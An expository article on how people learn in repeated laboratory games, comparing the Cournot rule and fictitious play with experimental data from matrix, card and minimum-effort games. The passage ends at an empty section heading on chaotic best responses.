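# How people learn in repeated laboratory games, and why deterministic best-response rules predict them poorly

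## Repeated games, best-response rules and measures of fit

Learning in games is a field of game theory and experimental economics that studies how people's choices change when they play the same game many times. A game is any situation in which each person's earnings also depend on what the others choose, such as two firms deciding how much to produce for one market. Economists have long used two rules to describe what a learning player does next. Under the Cournot rule, the player makes the choice that would have earned the most against the opponents' last choices. Under fictitious play, the player makes the choice that earns the most against the opponents' average choices so far. Both rules are deterministic, meaning that the payoffs and the history of play determine a single action, except when there are ties. Since the 1950s, experimenters have compared rules of this kind with the choices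 of volunteers in laboratories and found that the volunteers often choose differently.

### Payoff tables, best responses and equilibrium

The smallest interesting games have two players with two actions each, and a table of four cells describes them completely. The example here comes from an experiment at New York University that Nyarko and Schotter used to test several theories of learning in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets* (2000). Their main account of the experiment is *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (2002). The two players, Row and Column, each pick Green or Red without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

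| | Column plays Green | Column plays Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Row plays Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

Row earns more when the colours match and Column earns more when they differ.

A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes the others will do. Suppose Row believes that Column will play Green with probability q. Row's expected payoff is then 6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q from playing Green and 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q from playing Red. These are equal at q = 0.4, so Row's best response is Green if q is higher and Red if it is lower.

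A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. No cell of this table is an equilibrium, because in every cell one of the players would gain by switching colour. The game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities that make the other indifferent between the colours. Row is indifferent when Column plays Green with probability 0.4, as above. If Row plays Green with probability p, Column expects 5 − 3p from Green and 3 + 2p from Red, which are equal at p = 0.4. So each plays Green with probability 0.4 and Red with probability 0.6. The prediction is odd because at equilibrium Row expects 4.2 from either colour, and so has no incentive to mix them in these proportions.

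### The game in the laboratory

In a repeated laboratory game, researchers show people such a table and pay them according to it. Nyarko and Schotter recruited undergraduates with no training in game theory from economics courses for sessions of one and a half to two hours. They played the game shown above for 60 rounds. Each point was worth 5 cents, and the students earned about 15 dollars on average. Subjects in experiments like this normally sit at computers and never learn who their opponents are.

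In one treatment, 28 students kept the same opponent for all 60 rounds (fixed matching). In another treatment, 28 students met a newly drawn opponent in every round (random matching). Someone with a fixed opponent may give up a little now in the hope of influencing what that opponent does later. Random matching removes most of this motive. Economists call a best response to a belief about the current round myopic because it ignores any plan to influence later play.

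The other feature is the information players receive after each round. They usually see the opponent's choice and their own payoff, but some experimenters withhold the opponent's choice, or even the payoff table. To follow the Cournot rule or fictitious play, players must know what opponents chose and what each action would have earned against those choices.

The stakes per decision are small. If Column plays Green with probability 0.6, a Row player who picks Red loses one point on average, or 5 cents. If the probability is 0.45, picking Red loses a quarter of a point on average, or just over a cent. Under an exact best-response rule, Row never picks Red in either case. The logit rule and other noisy rules of the 1990s make the smaller mistake more likely than the larger one.

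### The Cournot rule and fictitious play

Write π(a, s) for the payoff from one's own action a when the opponent plays s, and s with subscript t for the opponent's choice in round t. The Cournot rule for the next round is then

$$a_{t+1} \in \arg\max_a \; \pi(a, s_t).$$

The idea dates from 1838, when Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, considered two owners of identical springs who supply the same market. Each owner in turn sets the output that earns the most given the other's present output. If water costs nothing to produce and the price is 12 minus total output, for example, an owner's best output is half the difference between 12 and the other's output. When one owner starts with an output of 6, the successive replies are 3, 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125, approaching an equilibrium of 4 each. Cournot described the process as a series of reactions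 "constantly declining in amplitude".

In the colour game, play never settles under the same rule. If both players follow it from a first round of Green and Green, Row stays with Green while Column moves to Red. Row then moves to Red, Column returns to Green, and Row returns to Green, so after four rounds both are playing Green again. Each plays Green half the time, whereas the equilibrium frequency is 0.4.

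Fictitious play replaces the last choice with the whole record. A player counts how often the opponent has used each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

$$b_{t+1}(s) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{u=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[s_u = s], \qquad a_{t+1} \in \arg\max_a \sum_s b_{t+1}(s)\,\pi(a, s).$$

Here b is the belief, and the bold 1 equals one when the opponent used action s in round u and zero otherwise. The opponent has no record before the first round, so the first choice or a starting belief must be specified separately.

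Fictitious play began as a way of computing solutions to games. Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a short report for the RAND Corporation, presented several such procedures, some meant for digital computers. His 1951 article gave fictitious play its name, which reflects the fact that one person could carry out the play in thought. As a description of learning, it assumes that each player believes the opponent draws from fixed probabilities. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, call this belief erroneous because the opponent is learning too. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, adds that Brown had the players update their beliefs in turn, whereas nearly all later work has them update at the same time. The simultaneous version suits laboratory rounds, but two players who want to choose the same action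 and start on different ones may both switch, and so fail to match again.

Weighted fictitious play connects the two rules. Older rounds count for less, by a factor γ per round:

$$b_{t+1}(s) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[s_t = s] + \sum_{u=1}^{t-1}\gamma^u\,\mathbf{1}[s_{t-u} = s]}{1 + \sum_{u=1}^{t-1}\gamma^u}.$$

With γ = 0 only the last round counts, which is the Cournot rule. With γ = 1 all rounds count equally, which is fictitious play.

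Now suppose that Column's first five choices were Green, Green, Red, Green, Red. Row's next choice depends on γ.

| γ | Belief that Column plays Green | Expected payoff of Green | Expected payoff of Red | Row's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cournot rule) | 0 | 3 | 5 | Red |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 4.06 | 4.29 | Red |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 4.54 | 3.98 | Green |
| 1 (fictitious play) | 0.60 | 4.80 | 3.80 | Green |

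The prescribed choice changes at a γ of about 0.58. If Row picks Red after this history, that is some evidence of a short memory, but only if we assume Row was choosing a best response.

### Convergence and cycling in theory

Fictitious play owed much of its appeal to a theorem about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that when both players follow the rule in such a game, their records of past play approach equilibrium. The proof is by induction on the size of the payoff table. Over a long stretch of rounds, either every action is a best response at some point, which keeps the accumulated payoffs of the different actions close together, or some action goes unused and play proceeds as it would in a smaller game. The theorem covers the colour game because the two payoffs in every cell add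 up to 8, so subtracting 4 from each makes the game zero-sum.

However, only the frequencies converge. If both players start with Green and then follow fictitious play, Row plays Green for the first three rounds and Red for the next nine before returning to Green. After 12 rounds, Row's share of Green is 0.25 and Column's is 0.42. Two people mixing independently with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 would very rarely produce runs like that. So the rule and the equilibrium can give the same long-run averages but quite different forecasts for the next round.

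Convergence can also be slow. A common measure is the total the two players could gain if each best-responded to the other's record. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, so that halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted the conjecture with a game of ten actions per player. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that no rate of the form 1/t^c, with c a fixed positive number, holds for all zero-sum games. In their game with 20 actions, halving the gap takes about sixteen times as many rounds. The conjectured rate does hold for games with two actions per player, because Robinson's proof implies a bound of order 1/√t for them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play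 Cannot Converge to a Point*, showed that when a zero-sum game has many equilibria, the record can approach the set of equilibria without ever settling on one of them.

The theorem does not hold in general outside zero-sum games. Fictitious play converges when all players share the same payoffs, and in games with two actions each if the payoffs contain no ties of certain kinds. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gave the classic example in which it fails to converge. Each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. Row earns 1 when the choices match and 0 otherwise. Column earns 1 at (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2), with Row's choice listed first, and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third.

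Suppose play starts at (1, 1). Row has no reason to switch, but Column does better with 3 against Row's 1, and after enough rounds Column's beliefs lead Column to switch. At (1, 3) Row earns nothing and eventually moves to 3. Column then moves to 2, and play continues through (3, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 1) back to (1, 1). Each run at one pair of actions has to outweigh a longer history than the run before it, so the runs grow, in the limit by a factor of about 1.466 each time. A full circuit of six runs therefore takes almost ten times as long as the previous one, and the frequencies keep circling the equilibrium without approaching it. If the first run lasted one round and that factor held from the start, the first circuit would take about 19 rounds and the second about 190. A session of 60 rounds would show only the beginning of the pattern, which is one difficulty for later laboratory work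 on cycling.

Shapley suspected that fictitious play fails to converge only in games that mix coordination and competition. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found that it can also fail in some coordination games. In those games, players who follow rules with fading memory and small random disturbances coordinate in the long run with probability one, so noise is useful in theory as well as for describing how people play.

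### Scoring a rule against recorded choices

Researchers test a rule by giving it the history a subject saw before each round and comparing its forecast with the subject's next choice. The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of rounds in which the subject chose the action with the highest forecast probability. The hit rate is easy to interpret, but it doesn't account for confidence, so forecasts of 51 per cent and 99 per cent count the same.

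The mean squared deviation does take account of it. Let p be the forecast probability of Green in round t, and let a be 1 if the subject chose Green and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{MSD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - a_t)^2 .$$

A lower mean squared deviation (MSD) means a better fit, and a forecast of one half in every round scores 0.25. For a deterministic rule, the MSD is the share of rounds it predicts wrongly. In Nyarko and Schotter's fixed-matching sessions, fictitious play combined with a logit choice rule averaged 0.228, only slightly better than forecasting one half every time.

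A model can get a fairly good MSD with nearly constant forecasts, even when the subject's choices switch often. Nyarko and Schotter therefore computed a second MSD, which replaces p with the change in the forecast from one round to the next and a with the change in the choice. If a model's forecast never changes, its second MSD equals the share of rounds in which the subject switched colour. They also measured resolution, the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a model that always forecasts 0.5 and zero for one that always forecasts one action with certainty. Zero is the best score, and any deterministic rule gets it however often it is wrong, because resolution measures only how close the forecasts are to 0 or 1.

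Statisticians mostly fit models using the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices actually made. It is never positive, and higher is better. Over 60 rounds, a model that gives each of two actions probability 0.5 scores 60 × ln 0.5, or −41.6. Differences in score can be very small in a game like this one. If a subject played Green with probability 0.4 in every round, a model with exactly that probability would score −40.4 on average, which is only 1.2 higher.

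Adding parameters always improves a model's fit to the data used to estimate them, so researchers penalise each extra parameter. The Akaike criterion in effect deducts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion deducts half the logarithm of the number of observations, or about 2.0 for 60 rounds, which is more than the 1.2 just mentioned. Experience-weighted attraction, a model from the late 1990s that includes several simpler models as special cases, has six parameters in the colour game, not counting those in its choice rule. One subject's 60 choices provide about ten observations per parameter.

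Out-of-sample prediction is a harder test, in which the researcher estimates the parameters on some of the players or games and scores the model on others. Extra flexibility improves this score only if it captures patterns that also hold for the new players or games. Scoring a model on group averages rather than individual records can also hide differences between players. If 40 per cent of a group's choices are Green, the players may all mix, or some may always play Green while others never do.

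### The zero-likelihood problem

An exact best-response rule gives probability one to the action it prescribes and probability zero to every other. The likelihood of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so a single deviation from the rule makes the likelihood zero and its logarithm minus infinity, however well the rule predicts the other 39 or 59 choices. A rule that missed once and one that missed thirty times both score minus infinity, so the likelihood cannot rank them. The mixed-strategy equilibrium does not have this problem, because it gives both colours a positive probability in every round.

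Even infrequent deviations are enough to reject a deterministic rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a player has an 8 per cent chance of deviating from the rule in each round, independently of the other rounds. The chance of following it in every round is 0.92 to the power 40, or about 3.6 per cent, over 40 rounds and about 0.7 per cent over 60. A test that requires every choice to match the rule would reject it for almost all such players, although they follow it about 92 per cent of the time.

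We can fix this formal failure by giving the prescribed action a probability of 0.92 instead of one, and the alternative a probability of 0.08. The table compares the scores for a 40-round record with three deviations.

| Model | Mean squared deviation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0.075 | minus infinity |
| Same rule with an 8 per cent error rate | 0.069 | −10.7 |
| Coin toss | 0.25 | −27.7 |

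Both versions of the rule have a hit rate of 92.5 per cent and nearly the same MSD, but the log-likelihood goes from infinitely bad for the exact rule to far better than chance for the other. An infinitely bad likelihood is therefore weak evidence against the idea that people best-respond to past play. It shows that the exact rule makes no allowance for the errors people can be expected to make over 60 decisions.

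A substantive failure is a wrong forecast of where play goes. Fictitious play may predict that Row stays on Red for nine rounds when the actual player alternates between the colours, or it may converge to one equilibrium while the subjects settle on another. Slips at a constant rate would be spread evenly over the rounds. Misses that come in runs, or that all lean towards the same action, suggest that the rule misrepresents the player's beliefs or aims, and adding an error rate does not correct that. It can even hide the problem by making the likelihood finite when the rule predicts little better than chance. With a fitted error rate of 40 per cent, the log-likelihood per round is −0.673, against −0.693 for a coin toss.

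## Matrix-game experiments, 1950s to 1992

Psychologists ran many of the first experiments in which people played matrix games (games described by a payoff table) for a hundred rounds or more. They started from general theories of learning, and their rules for predicting choices involved neither best responses nor beliefs about an opponent. William Estes proposed a statistical theory of learning in 1950, and Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller set out a general version in *Stochastic Models for Learning* (1955).

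### Learning models from psychology

Let p be the probability that a subject chooses action A rather than B in round t. The Bush-Mosteller formula for the next round is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + a(1-p_t) - b\,p_t .$$

The numbers a and b lie between 0 and 1 and depend on what has just happened. In the simplest version, a reward for A sets a = θ and b = 0, which moves p a fraction θ of the way towards 1. A reward for B sets a = 0 and b = θ, which moves p the same fraction of the way towards 0. If θ is 0.1 and p starts at 0.5, a reward for A raises p to 0.55, and a reward for B then lowers it to 0.495.

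Psychologists often tested such models on guessing tasks. Suppose A is the correct guess with probability 0.7 in every round, whatever the subject does. Then p changes by θ(0.7 − p) on average, so subjects should end up guessing A about 70 per cent of the time. This pattern is called probability matching. Subjects who match are right in 58 per cent of rounds, compared with 70 per cent if they always guessed A.

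Patrick Suppes and Richard Atkinson applied models of this kind to pairs of players in *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Interactions* (1960). The table shows Row's probability of success in one of their games. Column's probability is one minus Row's.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Row plays B** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In equilibrium Row plays A with probability 0.375 and Column plays A with probability 0.875. The simple learning rule leads elsewhere. Let q be the probability that Column plays A, and suppose that a failure counts as a reward for the other action. Row's p stops drifting when it equals the chance that A gains strength in a round, either because A succeeds or because B fails:

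$$p = p\,(0.8-0.5q) + (1-p)(0.9-0.3q).$$

Solving this together with the corresponding equation for Column gives a p of about 0.59 and a q of about 0.60, if we ignore any correlation between the players' choices.

Twenty pairs played this game for 210 rounds knowing the payoff table, and another twenty pairs played without knowing it. No money was at stake. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, compared each group's choice frequencies with equilibrium in blocks of 30 rounds. The root-mean-square gap was 27 percentage points without the table and 28 with it, so knowing the payoffs brought players no closer to equilibrium. The learning rule's resting point is about 25 points from equilibrium on this measure. But players who chose each action half the time would be 28 points away, so the size of the gap only weakly supports the learning model.

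Longer experiments and higher stakes exposed the models' limits. Ward Edwards (1961) ran a guessing task for 1,000 trials, and his subjects came to choose the more frequent event more often than it occurred. Sidney Siegel and his co-authors (1964) found a similar shift when correct guesses earned money and wrong ones lost it. The simple formula predicts that people match the event's frequency, however long the task lasts and whatever a correct guess is worth. In both experiments, subjects moved from matching towards the best response, which is to choose the more frequent event every time. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, describe how interest in the models waned after such results.

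Some experimenters in the 1960s and early 1970s replaced one player with a programmed opponent. *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) recounts that people did not play their equilibrium strategy against a program that played its own. This is unsurprising, because the program's play in these two-action equilibria left people indifferent between the two actions. When the program used other fixed probabilities, people were generally able to exploit it. They could have done so by forming beliefs about the program or by repeating actions that had paid well.

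Equilibrium theory had fared no better than the learning models. In 1991, the political scientist Barry O'Neill wrote that by the mid-1960s "laboratory tests ceased almost completely" (quoted in Levitt, List and Reiley, 2009, *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*).

### O'Neill's card game

O'Neill thought the earlier tests had been unfair to the theory. Most had assumed that a player's satisfaction rises in proportion to the money won, and if that is wrong, the predicted probabilities are wrong too. In his *Nonmetric Test of the Minimax Theory of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (1987), each round had only two outcomes, a win or a loss of a fixed prize, so the prediction is the same for anyone who prefers winning. Minimax play means choosing the strategy that makes one's worst expected result as good as possible, which in a zero-sum game is an equilibrium strategy.

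Each player holds an Ace, a Two, a Three and a Joker, and both show a card at the same time. The table gives the winner.

| | Ace | Two | Three | Joker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ace** | Column | Row | Row | Column |
| **Two** | Row | Column | Row | Column |
| **Three** | Row | Row | Column | Column |
| **Joker** | Column | Column | Column | Row |

Suppose Column plays the Joker with probability j and divides the rest equally among the number cards. Row then wins with probability j by playing the Joker and with probability 2(1 − j)/3 by playing any number card. The two probabilities are equal at j = 0.4. A similar calculation for Column gives the same answer, so in equilibrium both play the Joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2. Row wins 40 per cent of the rounds.

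In O'Neill's experiment, 25 fixed pairs of players played 105 rounds each, and the winner of each round received a nickel. Walker and Wooders included the records of all 50 players in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), where they reanalysed the experiment alongside professional tennis matches. On average, Row players chose the Joker 36.2 per cent of the time and Column players 42.6 per cent. Row won 41 per cent of the rounds. O'Neill concluded that the theory described his subjects well.

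### The dispute over O'Neill's data

Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalyzed the same data and found much less support for equilibrium. They compared the players' card frequencies with the predicted ones and tested whether either player's earlier choices helped predict a player's next card. In equilibrium, earlier choices should not help, because each choice is an independent random draw. Brown and Rosenthal found strong serial correlation, meaning that choices in different rounds were related, and several players' choices depended significantly on their opponents' earlier choices. Play did not move closer to equilibrium as the players gained experience.

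They took this as evidence that the players themselves had rejected equilibrium as a model of their opponents. That is a reasonable reading of the dependence on opponents' moves, but much of the serial correlation may have a simpler source. Walker and Wooders counted how often each player switched between the Joker and the number cards. For 15 of the 50 players, the count was inconsistent with independent draws, and 13 of those 15 switched too often. People also switch too often when asked to produce random sequences without an opponent, so frequent switching is weak evidence of what the players believed.

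O'Neill (1991) replied in *Comments on Brown and Rosenthal's Reexamination* that showing a theory is not "exactly correct" differs from showing that it is not close. He had a strong case for the group frequencies. Each role supplied 2,625 choices, so if the draws were independent, chance would move the overall share of Jokers by only about one percentage point. The Row players' share was 3.8 points below the equilibrium prediction of 40 per cent, which is enough to reject equilibrium, yet 40 per cent is still a good forecast of 36. Forecasting that players use all four cards equally often would have missed by 11 points for Row and 18 for Column.

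The case for equilibrium is much weaker for individuals, who played the Joker anywhere from 16 to 72 per cent of the time. A player who chose it at random with probability 0.4 would play it between 32 and 52 times in about 96 per cent of sessions. About two of the 50 players should therefore have fallen outside that range, but 14 did. Equilibrium also implies that a player wins equally often with the Joker and with the other cards. Walker and Wooders rejected this for ten players at the 5 per cent level, where chance would produce two or three rejections.

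Okano's (2008) replication, *Minimax Play by Teams*, had the same mixture of results. It used colours instead of cards because O'Neill's subjects had favoured the Ace. Across 18 pairs of individuals, every combination of choices occurred within about two percentage points of its predicted frequency. But individual players' frequencies were further from equilibrium, and their choices were again serially correlated.

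O'Neill's distinction is sound, but it does not settle the dispute. Equilibrium predicted the group's average closely but often predicted individual players' frequencies poorly. It also gives the same forecast for the next card in every round, so it misses any predictive information in the history of play. The two sides had no agreed measure of closeness. Erev and colleagues later proposed one, the number of pairs of players one would have to watch before their average predicted a new pair as well as the theory does.

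### Rapoport and Boebel's larger game

Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel kept O'Neill's win-or-lose design but gave each player five actions in *Mixed Strategies in Strictly Competitive Games* (1992). Row's A wins only against A, and Row's B wins against C, D and E. Each of Row's other actions wins against B and against one of C, D and E. In equilibrium, both players choose A with probability 3/8, B with probability 1/4, and C, D and E with probability 1/8 each. According to Mookherjee and Sopher's *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (1997), ten pairs played 240 rounds face to face, changing roles and opponents halfway.

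The departures from equilibrium were larger than O'Neill's. The table gives the typical gaps implied by Sarin and Vahid's figures, and the gap that chance alone would produce if everyone chose actions independently with the equilibrium probabilities. It includes Malcolm and Lieberman's (1965) two-action zero-sum game, which nine pairs played for chips worth money.

| Experiment | Actions per player | Typical gap, in percentage points | Gap expected from chance |
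|---|---|---|---|
| Suppes and Atkinson, known payoffs | 2 | 27.6 | 1.7 |
| Malcolm and Lieberman | 2 | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| O'Neill | 4 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Rapoport and Boebel, win 10 or lose 6 | 5 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Rapoport and Boebel, win 15 or lose 1 | 5 | 10.3 | 2.7 |

Sampling error could explain much of O'Neill's small gap, but Rapoport and Boebel's gaps are too large for that. The two versions of their game differ only in the payments, and in both a win is worth 16 units more than a loss. Equilibrium predicts identical play in the two versions, so the difference between the gaps of 6.9 and 10.3 points is due either to chance or to an effect that the theory leaves out.

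Mookherjee and Sopher suspected that larger games are harder to play well, and cited other experiments in which fully informed players with two actions each came close to equilibrium. The table cannot confirm this, since its two smallest games have the largest gaps. The experiments also differed in payoffs, whether money was at stake, and how the experimenters presented the game.

### What the records imply about best responses

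None of these experiments directly tested the Cournot rule or fictitious play. Suppes and Atkinson compared equilibrium with models of reward. O'Neill tested equilibrium alone, as did Rapoport and Boebel. Brown and Rosenthal came closer by testing whether past choices helped to predict the next one, but they did not test whether the next choice was a best response to the past ones. The programmed opponents gave people something definite to respond to, although success against them does not show which rule a person used.

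O'Neill's totals nevertheless show that at least 23 of the 25 Row players broke the Cournot rule at some point. Under that rule, Row plays the Joker if and only if Column played it in the round before. Over a session, the two players' Joker counts can therefore differ by at most one, but they differ by more in 23 pairs.

A single slip would be enough for that, but the rules failed far more often for the most lopsided pair. Column played the Joker 76 times and Row only 35, so Row broke the Cournot rule in at least 40 rounds. Fictitious play does better but still fails in at least 11 rounds. Column used only 29 number cards in the whole session, so from round 60 onwards Jokers made up more than half of Column's record and the Joker was Row's best response. Row played it at most 35 times in those 46 rounds. Row won 83 per cent of rounds when playing the Joker and 21 per cent of the others, so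 a rule based on past rewards would also have favoured more Jokers.

The average choices raise a similar difficulty. Column players used the Joker slightly more than 40 per cent of the time, so the Joker was Row's better card, but Row players used it less than 40 per cent of the time. Column players did lean towards their own better card, which was also the Joker. However, against the other role's average play, the better card earned Row only about 0.2 cents more per round, and Column about 0.3 cents more.

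Any better model of these players had to let past play change the probability of each choice without determining the choice. Mookherjee and Sopher built such models by estimating how past payoffs and opponents' past choices changed the odds of each action. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, returned to the psychologists' idea that people repeat choices that have earned good payoffs.

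## Experiments where best response predicts the wrong path, 1990 to 2015

In O'Neill's card game, players who ignored the best response gave up a fraction of a cent per round. But in coordination games and markets with several sellers, the Cournot rule predicts what a whole group will choose, sometimes round by round. A group that chooses differently can earn much more or much less than the prediction implies.

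### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people play a game in which each person chose an effort from 1 to 7. A player's payoff in dollars depended on the player's own effort e and on the lowest effort in the group, m:

$$\pi = 0.60 + 0.20\,m - 0.10\,e .$$

The table shows some of the payoffs.

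| Own effort | Minimum 7 | Minimum 5 | Minimum 3 | Minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **5** | | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **3** | | | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **1** | | | | 0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same effort, no player gains by changing theirs alone, so each of the seven effort levels gives an equilibrium. Everyone prefers the equilibrium at effort 7, which pays each player $1.30, to the one at effort 1, which pays $0.70. But if even one person chooses effort 1, a player who chose 7 earns $0.10.

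The experimenters announced the minimum after each round. Under the Cournot rule, players then match it, so a group whose first minimum is 3 plays 3 from the second round on. The exception is a player who was alone at 3, whose best response to the others' last choices is to move up to the second-lowest effort. The others come down to 3 in the same round, so the minimum stays at 3 and the lone player returns to it in the third round. Fictitious play also keeps the group at 3, because 3 is the best response when every past minimum was 3.

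In most groups, the minimum effort fell after the first round. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that 72 per cent of the subjects reached effort 1 within ten rounds, and that it was the most common effort in every group by the tenth. Only 2 per cent had started there, and 31 per cent had started at 7. Two per cent amounts to about one person for every three groups, so the minimum in most groups must have started above 1. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, counted 13 instances in which the minimum could still fall, and it fell in 9 of them.

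Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. The experimenters next removed the cost of effort, so 7 was at least as good as any other choice, whatever the others did. Immediately, 84 per cent of the subjects chose 7, and 96 per cent had reached it by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent reached effort 1 within five rounds. The same people raised or lowered their effort as the incentives changed, and did so faster than before.

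A player who chose an effort below the last minimum broke the Cournot rule, but may still have been choosing a best response to some belief. One more unit of effort costs 10 cents and returns 20 if everyone else's effort is at least as high, so it is worth making if the chance of that is above one half. After a minimum of 3, dropping from 3 to 2 can therefore make sense only for a player who thinks there is at least an even chance that someone else will choose 2 or lower. Neither the Cournot rule nor fictitious play allows such a belief, because no past minimum was that low.

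In pairs with the same payoffs, efforts drifted with no clear trend when partners changed every round. When partners stayed together, 90 per cent of the subjects reached effort 7 within seven rounds, although matching the pair's last minimum would have kept each pair at its first-round minimum. Crawford thought that players in fixed pairs, unlike those in the other treatments, were trying to influence their partners' later choices. The Cournot rule thus failed to predict both the fall in effort in large groups and the rise in fixed pairs, but only the fall needs an explanation that assumes players are myopic.

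### The median game

In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), the same three experimenters replaced the minimum with the median, the middle effort in a group of nine. The main version paid

$$\pi = 0.60 + 0.10\,M - 0.05\,(M-e)^2$$

dollars, where M is the median. A player does best by matching the median, and everyone earns more when the median is higher. Two other versions changed the penalty for missing the median or removed the reward for a high one.

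Here the Cournot rule predicts that the first median lasts forever, and all twelve groups did end at their first median. But it also predicts that everyone chooses that median by the second round, and the groups usually took several rounds to settle. In the main version, all six groups settled on an effort below 7 and so earned less than they could have.

In 1993, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found a way to move such groups. In each round they auctioned nine places in the median game among 18 people. The price rose to a level that players could recover only if the median was 7. With the payoffs above, for example, a player who paid 1.25 dollars for a place would lose money at any lower median. All eight groups converged to effort 7 within three to five rounds. Players could learn about one another's intentions from the price before they chose an effort, and a rule based only on past efforts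 leaves out that information.

### Crawford's adaptive model

Crawford wanted one account of learning that would let the minimum fall and the median stay put. Write x for the effort that player i thinks best in round t, and y for the announced minimum or median. The central equation in the 1997 paper by Crawford is, in the form used for most of the analysis,

$$x_{i,t} = \beta\,y_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,x_{i,t-1} + \zeta_{i,t}.$$

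Each round, a player closes a share β, between 0 and 1, of the gap between their last effort and the last announcement. The term ζ is a random shock with mean zero, drawn separately for each player, and its variance shrinks as play goes on. With β = 1 and no shocks, the equation gives the Cournot rule. If β shrinks roughly as one divided by the number of rounds played, the equation gives a version of fictitious play. The model treats effort as continuous, and players round it to a whole number.

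If there are no shocks after the opening round, the minimum never changes. With a minimum of 3 and β of 0.25, a player at 7 moves to 6 and a player at 4 moves to 3.75. The player at 3 stays there, and everyone else moves closer to 3 without going below it. The median also stays fixed when players adjust toward it, because they approach it from both sides without crossing it. Partial adjustment alone therefore explains why groups settle slowly, but, like the Cournot rule, it cannot explain changes in the minimum.

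The shocks allow the group's minimum to change. If the player at 3 becomes more pessimistic and chooses 2, the minimum drops to 2 and the group starts moving towards it. If the same player becomes more optimistic and chooses 4, others near the bottom may still keep the minimum low. Shocks that average zero for each player therefore push the minimum down. They don't bias the median, because as many players are above it as below.

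The size of this drift depends on the group. Among 15 draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 1.74 standard deviations below the mean. If the players' efforts have a standard deviation of σ, they see a minimum about 1.74σ below their average effort and move a fraction β of the way towards it. Adding up these movements over all rounds gives an approximate average for the final effort:

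$$\alpha_0 + \mu\,\beta\,S .$$

Here α₀ is the average initial effort, μ is −1.74 for the minimum of 15 players and 0 for a median, and S is the sum of the standard deviations over the rounds. For the large minimum-effort groups, Crawford estimated α₀ at 5.45 and β at 0.25, and S was very unlikely to be below 10. With S at 10 or more, the forecast is at most 5.45 − 1.74 × 0.25 × 10, or 1.10. For the three versions of the median game, the forecast equals the initial average because μ is 0, and Crawford estimated that average at 4.71, 4.75 and 6.26.

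The model correctly predicts the direction of movement in both games. Only the predicted amount of movement depends on fitted parameters, because μ, which determines the direction, comes from the rules of the game and the number of players. Crawford estimated the parameters separately for each treatment, from the same choices the model was then used to explain, and S was hard to estimate in the treatment where it matters most. Theory also does not explain the size of the shocks, which represent differences in belief between people with the same information and payoffs.

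The estimated model also predicts a little more movement in the median game than the experimenters saw. In the main version, the first median accounts for only 46 per cent of the variation in the model's final medians. If the model is right, chance probably played some part in all twelve groups staying at their first median.

Crawford's account differs from evolutionary theories in which players make random changes at a constant rate, because its shocks shrink over time. As that rate approaches zero, those theories also predict the lowest effort in the minimum game, and they allow any effort in the median game. But they describe a very long run in which groups keep moving between equilibria, and their predictions do not depend on where a group starts. The laboratory groups mostly settled within ten rounds, and those playing the median game settled where they had begun.

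Players in this model always choose best responses to their beliefs, and the randomness is in the beliefs. An observer who knows only past play sees deviations from the Cournot rule, but cannot easily tell whether a player made an unusual forecast or chose by mistake.

### A game with a chaotic best response

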